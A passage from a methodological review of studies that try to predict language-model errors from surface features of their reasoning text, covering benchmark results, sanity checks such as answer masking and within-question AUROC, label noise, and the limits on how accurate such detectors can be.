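Sadi and colleagues also found a labelling mistake that had probably made hedges look more useful than they are. Raters had marked many requests for clarification, such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", as wrong answers. The researchers reclassified 247 pure clarifications and refusals as abstentions and excluded them from the error rates. Otherwise, many would presumably have counted as hedged errors, even though asking what a question means is not an error.

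### Length and connectives

Wrong answers often come with longer reasoning, but not always. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that accuracy on Omni-MATH fell by 6.2 percentage points per additional 1,000 words for DeepSeek-R1 and by 3 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They found no pattern on Humanity's Last Exam. They suggest that length predicts errors only on problems of intermediate difficulty, which a model can often but not always solve. This explanation fits the data, but two benchmarks that also differ in subject are limited evidence for it. Adding length to the 25 words in their detector lowered its performance on both the benchmark used for training and the other one.

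In the classroom data, explanations of right labels were shorter than explanations of wrong labels for most talk moves. The exception was getting students to relate to another's ideas, where explanations of right labels were longer, with a median of about 22 words. Ahtisham and colleagues point out that a good explanation of this move has to mention a teacher and two students, which takes more words. For this move, an evaluator who flagged long explanations as likely errors would tend to flag right labels instead of wrong ones.

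Causal connectives such as "because" and "therefore" predict errors poorly, even though people normally use them to signal an inference. Ahtisham and colleagues found 0.18 causal words per 100 words in explanations of right labels and 0.12 in explanations of wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.015), and they describe causal connectives as characteristic of valid reasoning. But the explanations are only 22 words long on average, so there is about one causal word per 25 explanations of right labels and one per 38 explanations of wrong ones. Since nearly all the explanations have none, an evaluator can infer almost nothing from their absence.

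Contrastive words such as "but" and "except" were about equally common in both groups. In the longer chains of thought, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found only one word, "so", that was linked to right answers across both models and benchmarks, and they think the link was probably due to chance. Words that predict errors were much easier to find than words that predict success.

### Mathematics, medicine, science and code

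These studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much the subject matters. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, tested one set of features on three subjects with the same models. Their main project was a training method that rewards a model for being confident only when its reasoning supports its answer, and the feature test was a side experiment. They measured:

- length, number of steps and average sentence length
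- hedges, connectives and words that suggest backtracking, such as "wait"
- digits, repeated phrases and vocabulary range

They then used logistic regression, which combines the features into a probability by giving each a weight, to predict whether the answer was right. Each test used 500 multiple-choice questions. The AUROC scores for the models before any extra training were:

| Model | Mathematics (MathQA) | Medicine (MedQA) | Elementary science (OpenBookQA) |
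|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.820 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0.495 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.694 | 0.537 | 0.560 |

With 500 questions, sampling error can move a useless detector's AUROC about 0.05 to 0.07 away from 0.5. Three of the six medical and science scores therefore can't be distinguished from guessing, and a fourth is borderline. Xiong and colleagues call the signal "useful but limited" and suggest that answers in these two subjects depend more on what the model knows. That explanation seems right, since a model that has learned a false fact can state it in the same style as a true one.

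The mathematics scores are better, and 0.82 is respectable for features this simple, but some of that accuracy might come from detecting unfinished outputs. The researchers counted any output without a readable final answer as wrong, and length and step counts could help identify outputs that stopped too early.

Training also changed how well the features predicted errors. On mathematics, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 fell from 0.665 to 0.592 after reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers, and rose to 0.741 after the researchers' own method. The questions and features stayed the same. An evaluator who validates a detector on one version of a model can't assume it will work equally well on the next.

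Chi (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Not in the Text*, found an even wider spread between subjects with a single model, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The data are 31,040 chains of thought, with 64 attempts at each problem. Chi cut each text into blocks of 40 words and measured how much vocabulary the blocks shared, a rough sign of how often the text returns to earlier material. The detector also used the probabilities the model gave each token, which aren't surface features. Chi kept all attempts at a problem together, in either the training or the test data.

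With the whole text available, the AUROC was 0.982 on competition mathematics, 0.841 on graduate-level science questions and 0.407 on programming problems. Only the mathematics score is good evidence for surface features. The most important feature there was how often the text returned to earlier vocabulary. Chi also averaged AUROC over ten points in the text. By that measure, a detector that used only token probabilities scored 0.685 on mathematics, against 0.968 for the full detector. On science questions the token-probability detector scored 0.809 and the full detector 0.827, so word overlap added little. The published 95% interval for the 0.827 is 0.775 to 0.822, which excludes the estimate itself and suggests a mistake somewhere in the science figures.

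An AUROC of 0.982 is very high, but it could partly come from telling hard problems from easy ones. Most attempts at a hard problem fail, and most of them probably wander, so a detector could score well without distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same problem. To guard against this, Chi also used the detector to choose one of the 64 attempts at each problem. This raised accuracy by 10.0 percentage points in mathematics and 8.0 in science, so the detector has some ability to distinguish attempts at the same problem. In programming, accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

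The programming AUROC of 0.407 means that the detector rated failed solutions above working ones more often than the reverse. Patterns that it had learned from some problems were misleading on others. Chi made several attempts to fix this:

- designing 83 features especially for code, of which the best had an AUROC of 0.565
- replacing the linear model with a small neural network, which scored about 0.50
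- training a separate detector on 19 surface features, which scored 0.481 on unseen problems

Chi's explanation is that whether a program works depends on what happens when it runs, and a fluent description of a loop doesn't show whether the loop ends at the right point. The experiments don't prove this explanation, as Chi acknowledges, and they involve only one model. But they make it unlikely that one badly chosen set of features caused the failure.

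### Scoring the argument instead of the answer

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas chosen for having no clearly right answer, so they couldn't use answer labels. Instead, they scored how well each model could defend its argument. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the type of argument in a response and adapted a standard list of critical questions for that type. The model under test answered the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether the claims in its defence were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

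In 89.6% of cases, the two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the rest. An argument with insufficient support is much like one with a missing step, so these labels track faulty reasoning more closely than answer labels do. They still depend on the two language models' criteria for a good defence.

Hedges were more common in the defences that scored lowest for supporting their claims. These had 1.34 modal verbs of uncertainty, such as "might", per 100 words, compared with 0.88 in the others. First-person expressions of doubt appeared in 27.1% of the lowest-scoring defences and 18.7% of the others. Length differed little, with a median of 738 words in the lowest-scoring group and 767 in the highest. Contrastive connectives were slightly more common when individual answers lacked support but less common when the defence as a whole did, so they are not a reliable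 general warning sign.

Henselmans and colleagues compared averages and did not train a detector, so they have no F1 or AUROC to compare with the other results. The difference in hedging may also partly reflect the styles of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, which accounted for 67.8% of all failures. Claude used more modal verbs than the other models.

The more serious problem is that the label and the feature overlap. The judges marked a defence down if it weakened the original claim under questioning, and the usual way to weaken a claim is to add a word like "might". The judges were therefore partly penalising the hedge itself, so finding one in the text is not independent evidence of a fault. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring does not separate justified qualifications from evasive ones, although a careful person should sometimes qualify a claim in response to a good objection.

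None of these studies tests whether surface features predict step labels. *ProcessBench* and *Hard2Verify* both provide the expert judgements of individual steps needed for such a test, and measuring length, hedge rates and TF-IDF weights in their solutions would take little computation. The test would be most useful on solutions with right answers and wrong steps, because a detector could have an AUROC of 0.8 for wrong answers and still be no better than guessing on these solutions.

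### The results side by side

AUROC is the fairest basis for comparison because the test sets differ so much in prevalence. Two studies have flags at only a single threshold, so for them the table gives (1 + recall − false-alarm rate)/2, calculated from the published figures. This value usually understates the AUROC of the underlying scores. Any F1 in the baseline column is the score for flagging every item.

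| Task | Label | Features | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom talk moves (Ahtisham and colleagues) | Agreement with experts' label | TF-IDF word weights | AUROC 0.81; F1 for errors probably 0.79 (published F1 0.83) | AUROC 0.5; F1 0.63 (0.70 for the published class balance) |
| Omni-MATH (Vanhoyweghen and colleagues) | Answer | 25 words | AUROC 0.68; F1 0.68 | AUROC 0.5; F1 0.67 |
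| Humanity's Last Exam (Vanhoyweghen and colleagues) | Answer | 25 words | AUROC 0.61; F1 0.60 | AUROC 0.5; F1 0.67 |
| MathQA (Xiong and colleagues) | Answer | Length, hedges, connectives and others | AUROC 0.67 to 0.82 | AUROC 0.5 |
| MedQA (Xiong and colleagues) | Answer | Same | AUROC 0.54 to 0.59 | AUROC 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA (Xiong and colleagues) | Answer | Same | AUROC 0.50 to 0.61 | AUROC 0.5 |
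| Short factual answers (Sadi and colleagues) | Answer | Hedging, coded by people | AUROC 0.56; F1 0.36 | AUROC 0.5; F1 0.61 |
| Competition mathematics (Chi) | Answer | Word overlap and token probabilities | Average AUROC 0.97 | 0.69 for token probabilities alone |
| Graduate-level science (Chi) | Answer | Same | Average AUROC 0.83 | 0.81 for token probabilities alone |
| Programming (Chi) | Answer | Same | Average AUROC 0.43 | 0.51 for token probabilities alone |
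| Moral dilemmas (Henselmans and colleagues) | Model judges' score for the defence | Modal verbs, doubt, connectives, length | No detector; 1.34 modal verbs per 100 words in the weakest defences | 0.88 in the others |

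## What the detectors are responding to

A detector can predict wrong answers well without detecting any fault in the reasoning. If many models answered the question about the £80 coat, a detector could learn that replies containing "£52" are usually wrong. It would score almost perfectly, but it would do just as well if the replies contained only a price.

Researchers normally test detectors on new questions, so a detector can't succeed by memorising answers. It can still predict errors from other cues, including agreement among repeated answers, the topic and difficulty of the question, the model that wrote the text, and how researchers collected or labelled the data. To find out whether a detector depends on one of these cues, researchers can vary the cue or hold it constant and see whether the detector's score changes.

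### Replacing or deleting the final answer

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, did this for the announced answer. They had five models answer questions from four benchmarks, ten times per question, with step-by-step reasoning. MATH-500 has competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science. BBH-Tracking asks who holds which object after a series of swaps, and CausalT5K asks whether a causal claim is justified. The researchers then edited the responses in two ways:

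- **Force** replaces the final answer in every response with the correct one, in a uniform format.
- **Remove** deletes the steps that announce the answer, such as "Final Answer: 54".

Neither edit changes the rest of the reasoning. Each response keeps its original label, so a response that reached a wrong answer still counts as wrong after Force gives it the right answer. A detector that relies on the reasoning should therefore score about the same on both versions.

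Many detectors' scores changed when only the ending of the responses changed. One of the seven existing detectors tested, RACE, is meant to assess reasoning as well as answers. It combines the consistency of the reasoning across samples, the uncertainty of the answer, the fit between reasoning and answer, and the coherence of each text. Zollicoffer and colleagues multiply AUROC by 100, so guessing scores 50. On BBH-Tracking, with responses from Gemma 3 27B, RACE scored 76.17 under Force and 54.67 under Remove. On GPQA Diamond, with the same model, it scored 24.28 under Force, far worse than guessing, and 59.01 under Remove. The reasoning was the same in both versions, so the differences must come from how the responses ended.

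Some of the other results follow directly from the design. Exact-match repetition, a detector that measures how often the same final answer recurs, scored exactly 50 under Force for every model and benchmark because Force made all ten answers to each question identical. This confirms that the edit works, but nobody would have expected that detector to assess reasoning.

Force also creates a new fault. If a response calculates £52 and then gives £54 as its answer, the answer no longer follows from the steps. RACE checks for this kind of mismatch between reasoning and answer, which may be why it did better under Force than under Remove on BBH-Tracking, though this can't explain the score of 24.28. Remove doesn't create this mismatch, so it is the cleaner test.

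### How TRACT works

Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that the reasoning text does contain useful information about errors, even though many detectors rely on the answer instead. To support this, they built a detector called TRACT from 11 simple features. Their idea is that correct reasoning tends to settle, while incorrect reasoning wanders. The features come in three blocks:

- **Coherence** covers the average step. More question marks, more words per step and more steps that are no longer than the one before all raise the score, meaning that TRACT considers an error more likely.
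- **Structure** covers how the text develops. The score rises if hedges become more frequent towards the end, if step lengths become more irregular, or if one of the ten responses has a lot of steps. Colons, which often introduce cases or lists, lower it, and so does having at least one long step.
- **Content** mainly covers whether the ten responses use the same words, both in their middle steps and in their last ones. Less overlap raises the score. So does repeating a capitalised word, usually a name, from one step to the next.

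TRACT measures the divergence between two steps as 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the sets of words in each step, and averages this over all 45 pairs of responses. For example, two responses to the coat question might end with "Then 10% of 60 is 6, so the coat costs £54" and "Then 10% of 80 is 8, so the coat costs £52". Together they use 14 different words and share eight of them, so their divergence is 6/14, or 0.43.

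The features have equal weight within each block, after scaling, and TRACT needs no labelled examples. It combines the blocks as follows, where w is the average number of words per step:

TRACT = structure + (1 − α) × (coherence + content), with α = exp(−(w − 28)² / 100)

At 28 words per step, α is 1 and only structure counts. At 10 words per step, α is 0.04 and the coherence and content features have almost full weight. The weights are adjusted this way because a question in a long explanatory paragraph may be a sign of careful exposition instead of confusion. However, α also falls when steps are much longer than 28 words. At 45 words per step it is 0.06, so the coherence and content features count again even though the text is more like prose.

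These are the average AUROC scores across the five models, calculated from the published results:

| Benchmark | TRACT, unedited text | TRACT, Force | TRACT, Remove | Best other detector, Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.9 | 71.7 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.7 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| CausalT5K | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 58.6 |
| BBH-Tracking | 63.9 | 63.9 | 63.9 | 58.9 |

The averages conceal large differences between models. On BBH-Tracking, TRACT scored 84.05 with Nemotron 30B and 44.59 with Amazon's Nova Pro.

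### Whether TRACT's signal comes from the reasoning

Before computing anything, TRACT always deletes the steps that state the answer. Its scores on two of the benchmarks are identical in all three versions, presumably because the deletion left the same text each time, so they aren't strong evidence that TRACT is independent of the answer. On MATH-500, its average fell by about seven points under Force, and its score on responses from GPT-OSS-120B fell from 81.3 to 69.4. The edits probably changed some statements of the answer that TRACT's filter had missed.

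A larger problem is that TRACT needs ten responses to each question. Every feature combines information from all ten, and TRACT produces a single score for the question. It therefore can't distinguish a sound response from a faulty one to the same question. It also isn't a surface-feature detector in the sense used here, because such a detector needs only one output.

TRACT's best block on MATH-500 was content, which scored 80.3 alone and mostly measures agreement between samples. Evaluators already use agreement between final answers to predict errors, and agreement between last steps may be nearly the same. TRACT filters out text with phrases like "Final Answer:" and "The answer is", but it would keep "so the coat costs £54". If nine of ten responses end that way and one ends in £52, the content block will pick up the disagreement.

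Another detector's results suggest that answers remained after the deletions. Normalised semantic negentropy, which measures how much the samples agree in meaning, scored exactly 50 under Force for all five models on MATH-500, as expected if it relied on final answers. Under Remove, it scored 77.4 for GPT-OSS-120B and 79.7 for Nemotron 30B. It may have relied on answers in the remaining steps, though other differences in the text could also have contributed to these scores.

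Zollicoffer and colleagues also combined TRACT with each of the other detectors. For each model, the best combination raised average AUROC by 5 to 20 points over TRACT alone, and exact-match repetition was among the detectors that helped most consistently. Answer repetition therefore adds something to TRACT. For someone who already has ten answers, it matters more whether TRACT improves on repetition, which requires comparing the combination with repetition alone.

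The better evidence for their claim comes from the structure block, most of which describes how individual texts develop. It was the strongest single block on CausalT5K, scoring 66.3. The text therefore probably contains some signal beyond the answer, but it seems modest. A more convincing test would mask every mention of the answer, compute the features from one response, and compare right and wrong responses to the same question. Even then, the labels would record only whether the answer was right. Zollicoffer and colleagues call Force and Remove necessary checks, and say that passing them does not prove a detector verifies logical steps.

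### Difficulty and topic

A detector can have a high AUROC just by recognising hard questions, which was a concern with Chi's result on mathematics. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and gets nine right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. A detector gives every answer to the hard question the same high score and every answer to the easy one the same low score. Of the 100 possible pairs of a wrong answer and a right one, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one backwards. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.90, even though it cannot distinguish the right answer to the hard question from the wrong ones.

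Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, control for this with a within-question AUROC, which compares only right and wrong responses to the same question. The detector in the example would score 0.5, as would TRACT and any other detector that gives every response to a question the same score. Sharma and colleagues also split training and test data by question. Ahtisham and colleagues took the same precaution with lesson transcripts.

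Topic is a similar cue, because reasoning text usually repeats words from the question. If a model is bad at geometry, the word "triangle" will predict errors however good the argument is. Researchers can measure how much of a detector's performance comes from the question by training a second detector that sees only the question. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) includes a simple baseline of this kind, the number of words in the question and its accompanying context. If a detector that sees the reasoning does little better than one that doesn't, its score is not evidence that the reasoning was useful to it.

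The wording of a question can contain strong cues to its answer. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on words, word pairs and readability measures from the questions in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Cohen's kappa, which measured the classifiers' agreement with the correct answers, exceeded 0.2 on nine benchmarks and 0.6 on a benchmark about corporate lobbying and another about spatial reasoning. The classifiers can't reason about lobbying or space, so they must have used regularities in how the benchmarks were written. Some families of language models also did better on the questions that the classifiers got right, but Pacchiardi and colleagues caution that those questions may simply have been easier.

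Researchers can run the same test on their own data before using it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, wrote engineering problems in which some of the stated loads or speeds were physically impossible. In their earlier set, the size of the stated number alone identified the impossible problems with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. For the new set, they placed the numbers at controlled distances above and below each physical limit, and the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.57.

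### The type of argument

Some detectors look for fallacies in everyday arguments instead of wrong answers. Their benchmarks label each text with a fallacy, such as appeal to authority, or with "none". Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) argue in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* that a classifier can do well on these benchmarks by recognising the type of argument a text uses, without judging whether the text uses it properly.

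Many fallacies resemble a legitimate type of argument. Citing a climatologist on climate change is a reasonable appeal to expert opinion, but citing a talk-show host is fallacious. A benchmark can show whether a classifier distinguishes the two only if its "none" class includes legitimate appeals. Two annotators examined 183 "none" texts from four benchmarks and found only three that used the same type of reasoning as one of the fallacies without committing it. The rest were unrelated types of argument or not arguments at all.

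Singh and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the missing arguments. For each fallacious text, it wrote two arguments on the same topic, similar in length and style. The "matched" argument used the same type of reasoning correctly. The "wrong-scheme" argument was meant to use one of the other seven types correctly. Gemini wrote both from scratch because a classifier might flag a lightly edited fallacy for keeping most of its original wording. A DeepSeek model then filtered out unsuitable texts.

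A classifier trained on CoCoLoFa, a benchmark of news comments, flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's own "none" texts and 58.9% of the matched arguments. This increase could just mean that the classifier has trouble with machine-written text. The wrong-scheme arguments help test this because they came from the same process. The classifier gave them the label for their actual type of argument 85.9% of the time and the label of the original fallacy only 0.4% of the time. The original label was 40.9 percentage points more common for matched arguments than for wrong-scheme ones. Topic and machine-written style were similar in both sets, so they can't explain the difference.

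The matched arguments seem mostly sound. Human annotators judged 67 of 72 valid, and the classifier flagged 30 of the 53 from CoCoLoFa that they judged valid. The wrong-scheme arguments are less reliable. Annotators judged 77.5% of a sample of 40 valid, so some flags on them were probably correct, but even a bad argument of one type shouldn't get the label for another.

The evidence is weaker for general-purpose models that were not trained on these benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B showed the same pattern when asked to name a fallacy. But when asked only whether an argument was fallacious, all three flagged the matched arguments less often than the benchmark's own "none" texts. Having to choose from a list of fallacies may have caused many of the false alarms.

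The same control would be useful for reasoning text. If a detector flags "it is clear that" because the phrase often takes the place of a step in a proof, its test set should include proofs in which the phrase introduces something that really is clear.

### The writer

When a test set mixes outputs from models with different error rates, a detector can score above chance by recognizing each model's writing style. Suppose one model is wrong 20% of the time and another 60%, and each wrote half the outputs. A detector that can only tell which model wrote a text will have an AUROC of 0.71 on the whole set and 0.5 on each model separately. Ahtisham and colleagues trained their classifier for classroom labels on explanations from four models, so it might have benefited from this. Reporting AUROC for each model would show how much.

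An early experiment suggests that style is a much better guide to who wrote a text than to whether it contains errors. In 2019, several research groups were proposing to detect machine-written fake news by its style. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested the best detector of the time, part of a news-writing model called Grover. After retraining, the detector achieved a macro F1 of 0.94 at identifying news articles to which a language model had added a single sentence.

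Schuster and colleagues tested whether the detector could identify falsehoods. They had Grover answer questions about CNN articles and added the answers to the articles. Human annotators labelled the answers true or false. The detector's macro F1 was 0.71 for distinguishing true machine-written answers from false ones, and 0.83 for distinguishing machine-written answers from human-written ones in the same setting.

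Even the 71% accuracy was partly due to length. The annotators labelled an answer false if any statement in it was false, so false answers tended to be longer. A classifier that used only length was right 56% of the time, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. When the researchers kept only false answers of ten words or fewer, the detector's accuracy fell from 71% to 62%. In another test, they removed one "not" or "no" from each New York Times article and added one elsewhere. The detector's F1 was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

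People had trouble with the CNN articles too. One volunteer, who judged about 100 examples from the text alone, had an F1 of 0.68. A second volunteer, who could consult outside sources, had an F1 of 0.84. With only one person in each condition, the gap may partly reflect differences between the volunteers. But it makes sense, because a reader often can't tell whether a news report is true without checking other sources.

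Language models have changed greatly since 2019, but *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports similar results. It tested detectors on an open Meta model's answers to questions about scientists. Detectors that relied on the model's internal activations or its uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.66. A checker that could compare the answers with full profiles of the scientists had an AUROC of 0.81 in one version and 0.99 in another.

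### Length and labels

Length is so easy to measure that any more elaborate detector should have to beat it. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared several detectors with simple length measures on three sets of factual questions, using GPT-4o mini to label the answers. The average AUROC scores included:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
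| Semantic entropy (agreement in meaning across ten samples) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity (from token probabilities) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore (consistency of internal activations across samples) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of the answer itself | 0.671 | 0.693 |

Length performed nearly as well as far more complicated methods and beat some of them on Mistral's answers. Eigenscore's values correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may largely be a computationally intensive way to measure length.

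One way to check whether a detector is responding to length is to compare outputs of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides outputs into four equal groups by length and reports AUROC for each. Its detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four, so length differences could not explain those scores.

Length can predict errors simply because longer texts have more room for them. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of being false, 14% of three-sentence answers and 79% of 30-sentence answers will contain a falsehood. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of models' answers about chest X-rays, length alone had an AUROC of 0.843 for predicting whether an answer contained a false finding. Adding the model's confidence and information about the question raised this only to 0.858. Length was useless on narrow questions with short answers, where its AUROC was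 0.449.

The labels can also inflate a detector's score. Many researchers have labelled answers using ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* shows that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual threshold for being labelled correct, whether or not they were right, so any detector that responds to length will appear to find errors. On Mistral's answers to one set of questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o mini. Repeating the content of the answers four times raised the score with ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964, although the facts hadn't changed.

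### Controls for a detector study

A credible study should include most of these:

- **Edited answers.** Test the detector again after masking every mention of the final answer, including in the working.
- **Comparisons within questions.** Report AUROC for right and wrong responses to the same question, and keep all responses to a question on one side of the training split.
- **A question-only baseline.** Train a detector on the question without the reasoning.
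- **A length-only baseline.** Report its score, and the main detector's score on outputs of similar length.
- **Separate results for each model.** Include at least one model whose outputs were not in the training data.
- **Sound lookalikes.** Add sound reasoning that uses the same phrases and types of argument as the faulty examples.
- **Labels for the reasoning.** Have experts label the steps in at least a sample of outputs, including ones with right answers.

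## Why detection from surface features levels off

Most of the surface-feature detectors described so far have an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.85, and changing the classifier while keeping the same features usually moves the score by only a few points. Whether more work on a detector would help depends on how close it is to the detection ceiling, the best score any detector could reach with the same features, labels and data. The ceiling can be low because the features omit relevant information, because the labels contain mistakes, or because the model writes in much the same way whether or not it has made an error.

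### What the features leave out

If two texts have the same feature values, a detector that sees only those features must give them the same verdict. To find the best possible accuracy, sort all texts into groups with identical feature values. In each group, the detector can at best choose the more common label, and it will be wrong about the rest. Over all feature values x, this gives:

Best accuracy = Σₓ max[P(x and faulty), P(x and sound)]

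The simplest case is one feature with two values. Sadi and colleagues found a hedge in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. With equal numbers of wrong and right answers, the shares are:

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Best verdict | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedged** | 0.1235 | 0.0555 | Flag | 0.1235 |
| **Not hedged** | 0.3765 | 0.4445 | Don't flag | 0.4445 |

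The last column adds up to 0.568. A detector that uses only whether an answer contains a hedge can therefore be right at most 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More training data would give more precise estimates of these shares but wouldn't raise the limit.

The limit on accuracy depends on prevalence, the share of answers that are wrong. If only 10% are wrong, hedged right answers outnumber hedged wrong ones by four to one, so the most accurate detector never flags anything. That detector remains the most accurate at any prevalence below about 31%. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence. A detector reaches the highest possible AUROC by ranking feature values by P(x | faulty) / P(x | sound), and for hedging that maximum is 0.57.

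Adding features can raise the ceiling on accuracy and in principle never lowers it, but each new feature may add little. Suppose that 60% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones are long, and that length is unrelated to hedging within each class. Length alone allows an accuracy of 0.60. Using both features raises this only to 0.616, because hedging changes the best verdict for only one of the four combinations of length and hedging, short answers with a hedge. Lengths also overlap in real data. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, reports that right and wrong responses differ in average length but overlap too much for length to be a sufficient guide to any single response.

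The formula is harder to use when there are many features. The classroom detector built by Ahtisham and colleagues used thousands of word weights, and few explanations will match on every feature. If every text in a sample forms its own group, the formula gives a perfect accuracy of 1.0, because a detector could memorise the labels. The real ceiling is the best accuracy possible on new texts, which researchers have to estimate indirectly.

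This limit applies only to the features. The sound solution to the coat problem and the one with the wrong step have identical counts, but anyone who checks the second step in the text can tell them apart. Restoring some word order may not be enough. When Ahtisham and colleagues added two- and three-word phrases to their detector, F1 improved by less than 0.2%.

Language models can use some of what the counts discard. Pandit and colleagues had the three models that wrote the *Hard2Verify* solutions check their own steps. Each model agreed with the experts' labels on a larger share of steps than it had written correctly. This shows that the checks were better than approving every step, which would have matched the experts' labels only on the correct steps. It doesn't establish the researchers' suggestion that verifying a solution tends to be easier than producing one.

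Even the full text may not show whether an unverifiable claim is true. "The shop accepts returns for 60 days" is true of some shops and false of others, so no detector that sees only this sentence can always be right about it. "Geronimo was an Apache leader" is true regardless of context, but a checker has to know that already or look it up, so readers with outside sources have an advantage. A careful reader can still notice that the text gives no source for either claim and classify both as unverifiable, but that isn't enough to predict an answer label, which may depend on whether the claim is true.

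### Mistakes in the labels

A detector can be perfect and still get a mediocre score if the labels are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, a detector flags exactly those 100, and annotators give the wrong label to a random 5% of each class:

| | Labelled faulty | Labelled sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** (all really faulty) | 95 | 5 |
| **Not flagged** (all really sound) | 45 | 855 |

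The measured F1 is 2 × 95 / (2 × 95 + 5 + 45) = 190/240, or 0.79. Nearly a third of the outputs labeled "faulty" are actually sound, and each counts as a miss. With the same 5% label error rate, the perfect detector would score 0.95 at 50% prevalence and 0.43 at 2%.

Label errors also lower measured AUROC. At 10% prevalence, the perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of 0.84, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would measure 0.70. These figures assume that the errors are random. If annotators tend to approve fluent texts, a detector that responds to fluency can learn their errors and score higher than it should, much as length did with ROUGE labels.

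The number of mistakes to expect from annotators depends on what they have to judge. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had twelve models solve school-level word problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5 then inspected each solution, partly to look for a fault Beesetty calls "compositional collapse", in which a model mentions a condition of the problem and later drops or misapplies it. Native speakers judged 179 of the solutions without seeing Claude's verdicts.

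The native speakers and Claude agreed almost perfectly on whether the final answer was right, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.932. For the 142 answers they considered wrong, the native speakers also judged whether this fault was present. They agreed with Claude on only 50.7% of these, for a kappa of 0.093, which is close to chance. The published counts imply that a detector that reproduced Claude's labels exactly would have an F1 of 0.52 against the native speakers' labels, while flagging every answer would score 0.54.

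This could mean that the fault is too vague for anyone to identify consistently, so Beesetty had a second group of native speakers judge the same 142 solutions. The two groups agreed at a kappa of 0.659, leaving out 21 solutions that they found unclear. The problem was mostly in the instructions. Claude's original prompt defined the fault somewhat more broadly and told Claude to look for evidence of several faults in every solution. When Beesetty gave the same model the instructions written for people, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the cases that both could decide. A developer should therefore compare a sample of a model's fault labels with human judgements before training a detector on them.

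The human labels are also imperfect. The two groups disagreed on 20 of the 121 clear cases, so a detector that copied one group exactly would have an F1 of 0.80 against the other. A detector could score higher by being more consistent than either group, so this figure is not a ceiling, although researchers sometimes treat it as one. If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be right about 91% of the time. A perfect detector would then agree with each group about 91% of the time, while the groups agree with each other only 83% of the time.

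Some of the uncertainty comes from forcing each failure into a single category. In Beesetty's data, half of the wrong solutions showed signs of more than one kind of fault. The software assigned the first category that matched, and changing the order in which it tested them changed the share of failures attributed to compositional collapse from 26% to 76%. A detector trained on these labels to name the main fault would have learned this arbitrary order.

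Raters can agree closely and still mislabel responses. Two problems ask about spotted puppies, but their Bengali and Chinese translations omit that one owner's puppies have spots. The reference answer is 89%, while the translated text supports 11%. All twelve models failed both problems in both languages. The human and machine raters used the same reference answer, so they could agree that a response was wrong even when its argument followed from the translated question.

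Fault labels may be closer than answer labels to what the evaluator wants to know, but they are usually noisier. A detector's score may therefore fall when a researcher switches to them.

### Changes in the writer

A ceiling also depends on who wrote the texts. With equal numbers of faulty and sound texts, the best accuracy is (1 + D)/2, where D measures how different the two groups' features are:

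D = ½ Σₓ |P(x | faulty) − P(x | sound)|

For the hedges above, D is 0.136. If a newer model hedged equally often in right and wrong answers, D would be zero and the feature would be useless, even with the same labels and the same definition of a hedge.

Ahtisham and colleagues expect something like this to happen as models write more fluently. *Variation in Verification* (2025) supports this indirectly. It had language models judge whether other models' responses were correct, and the judges rejected wrong responses from weak models more easily than those from strong models. Weak models also contradicted themselves and made other obvious errors more often. But the judges could follow the argument, and finding a contradiction takes more than counting words. The result suggests that strong models' errors are harder to notice, but it doesn't show that their word counts have become uninformative.

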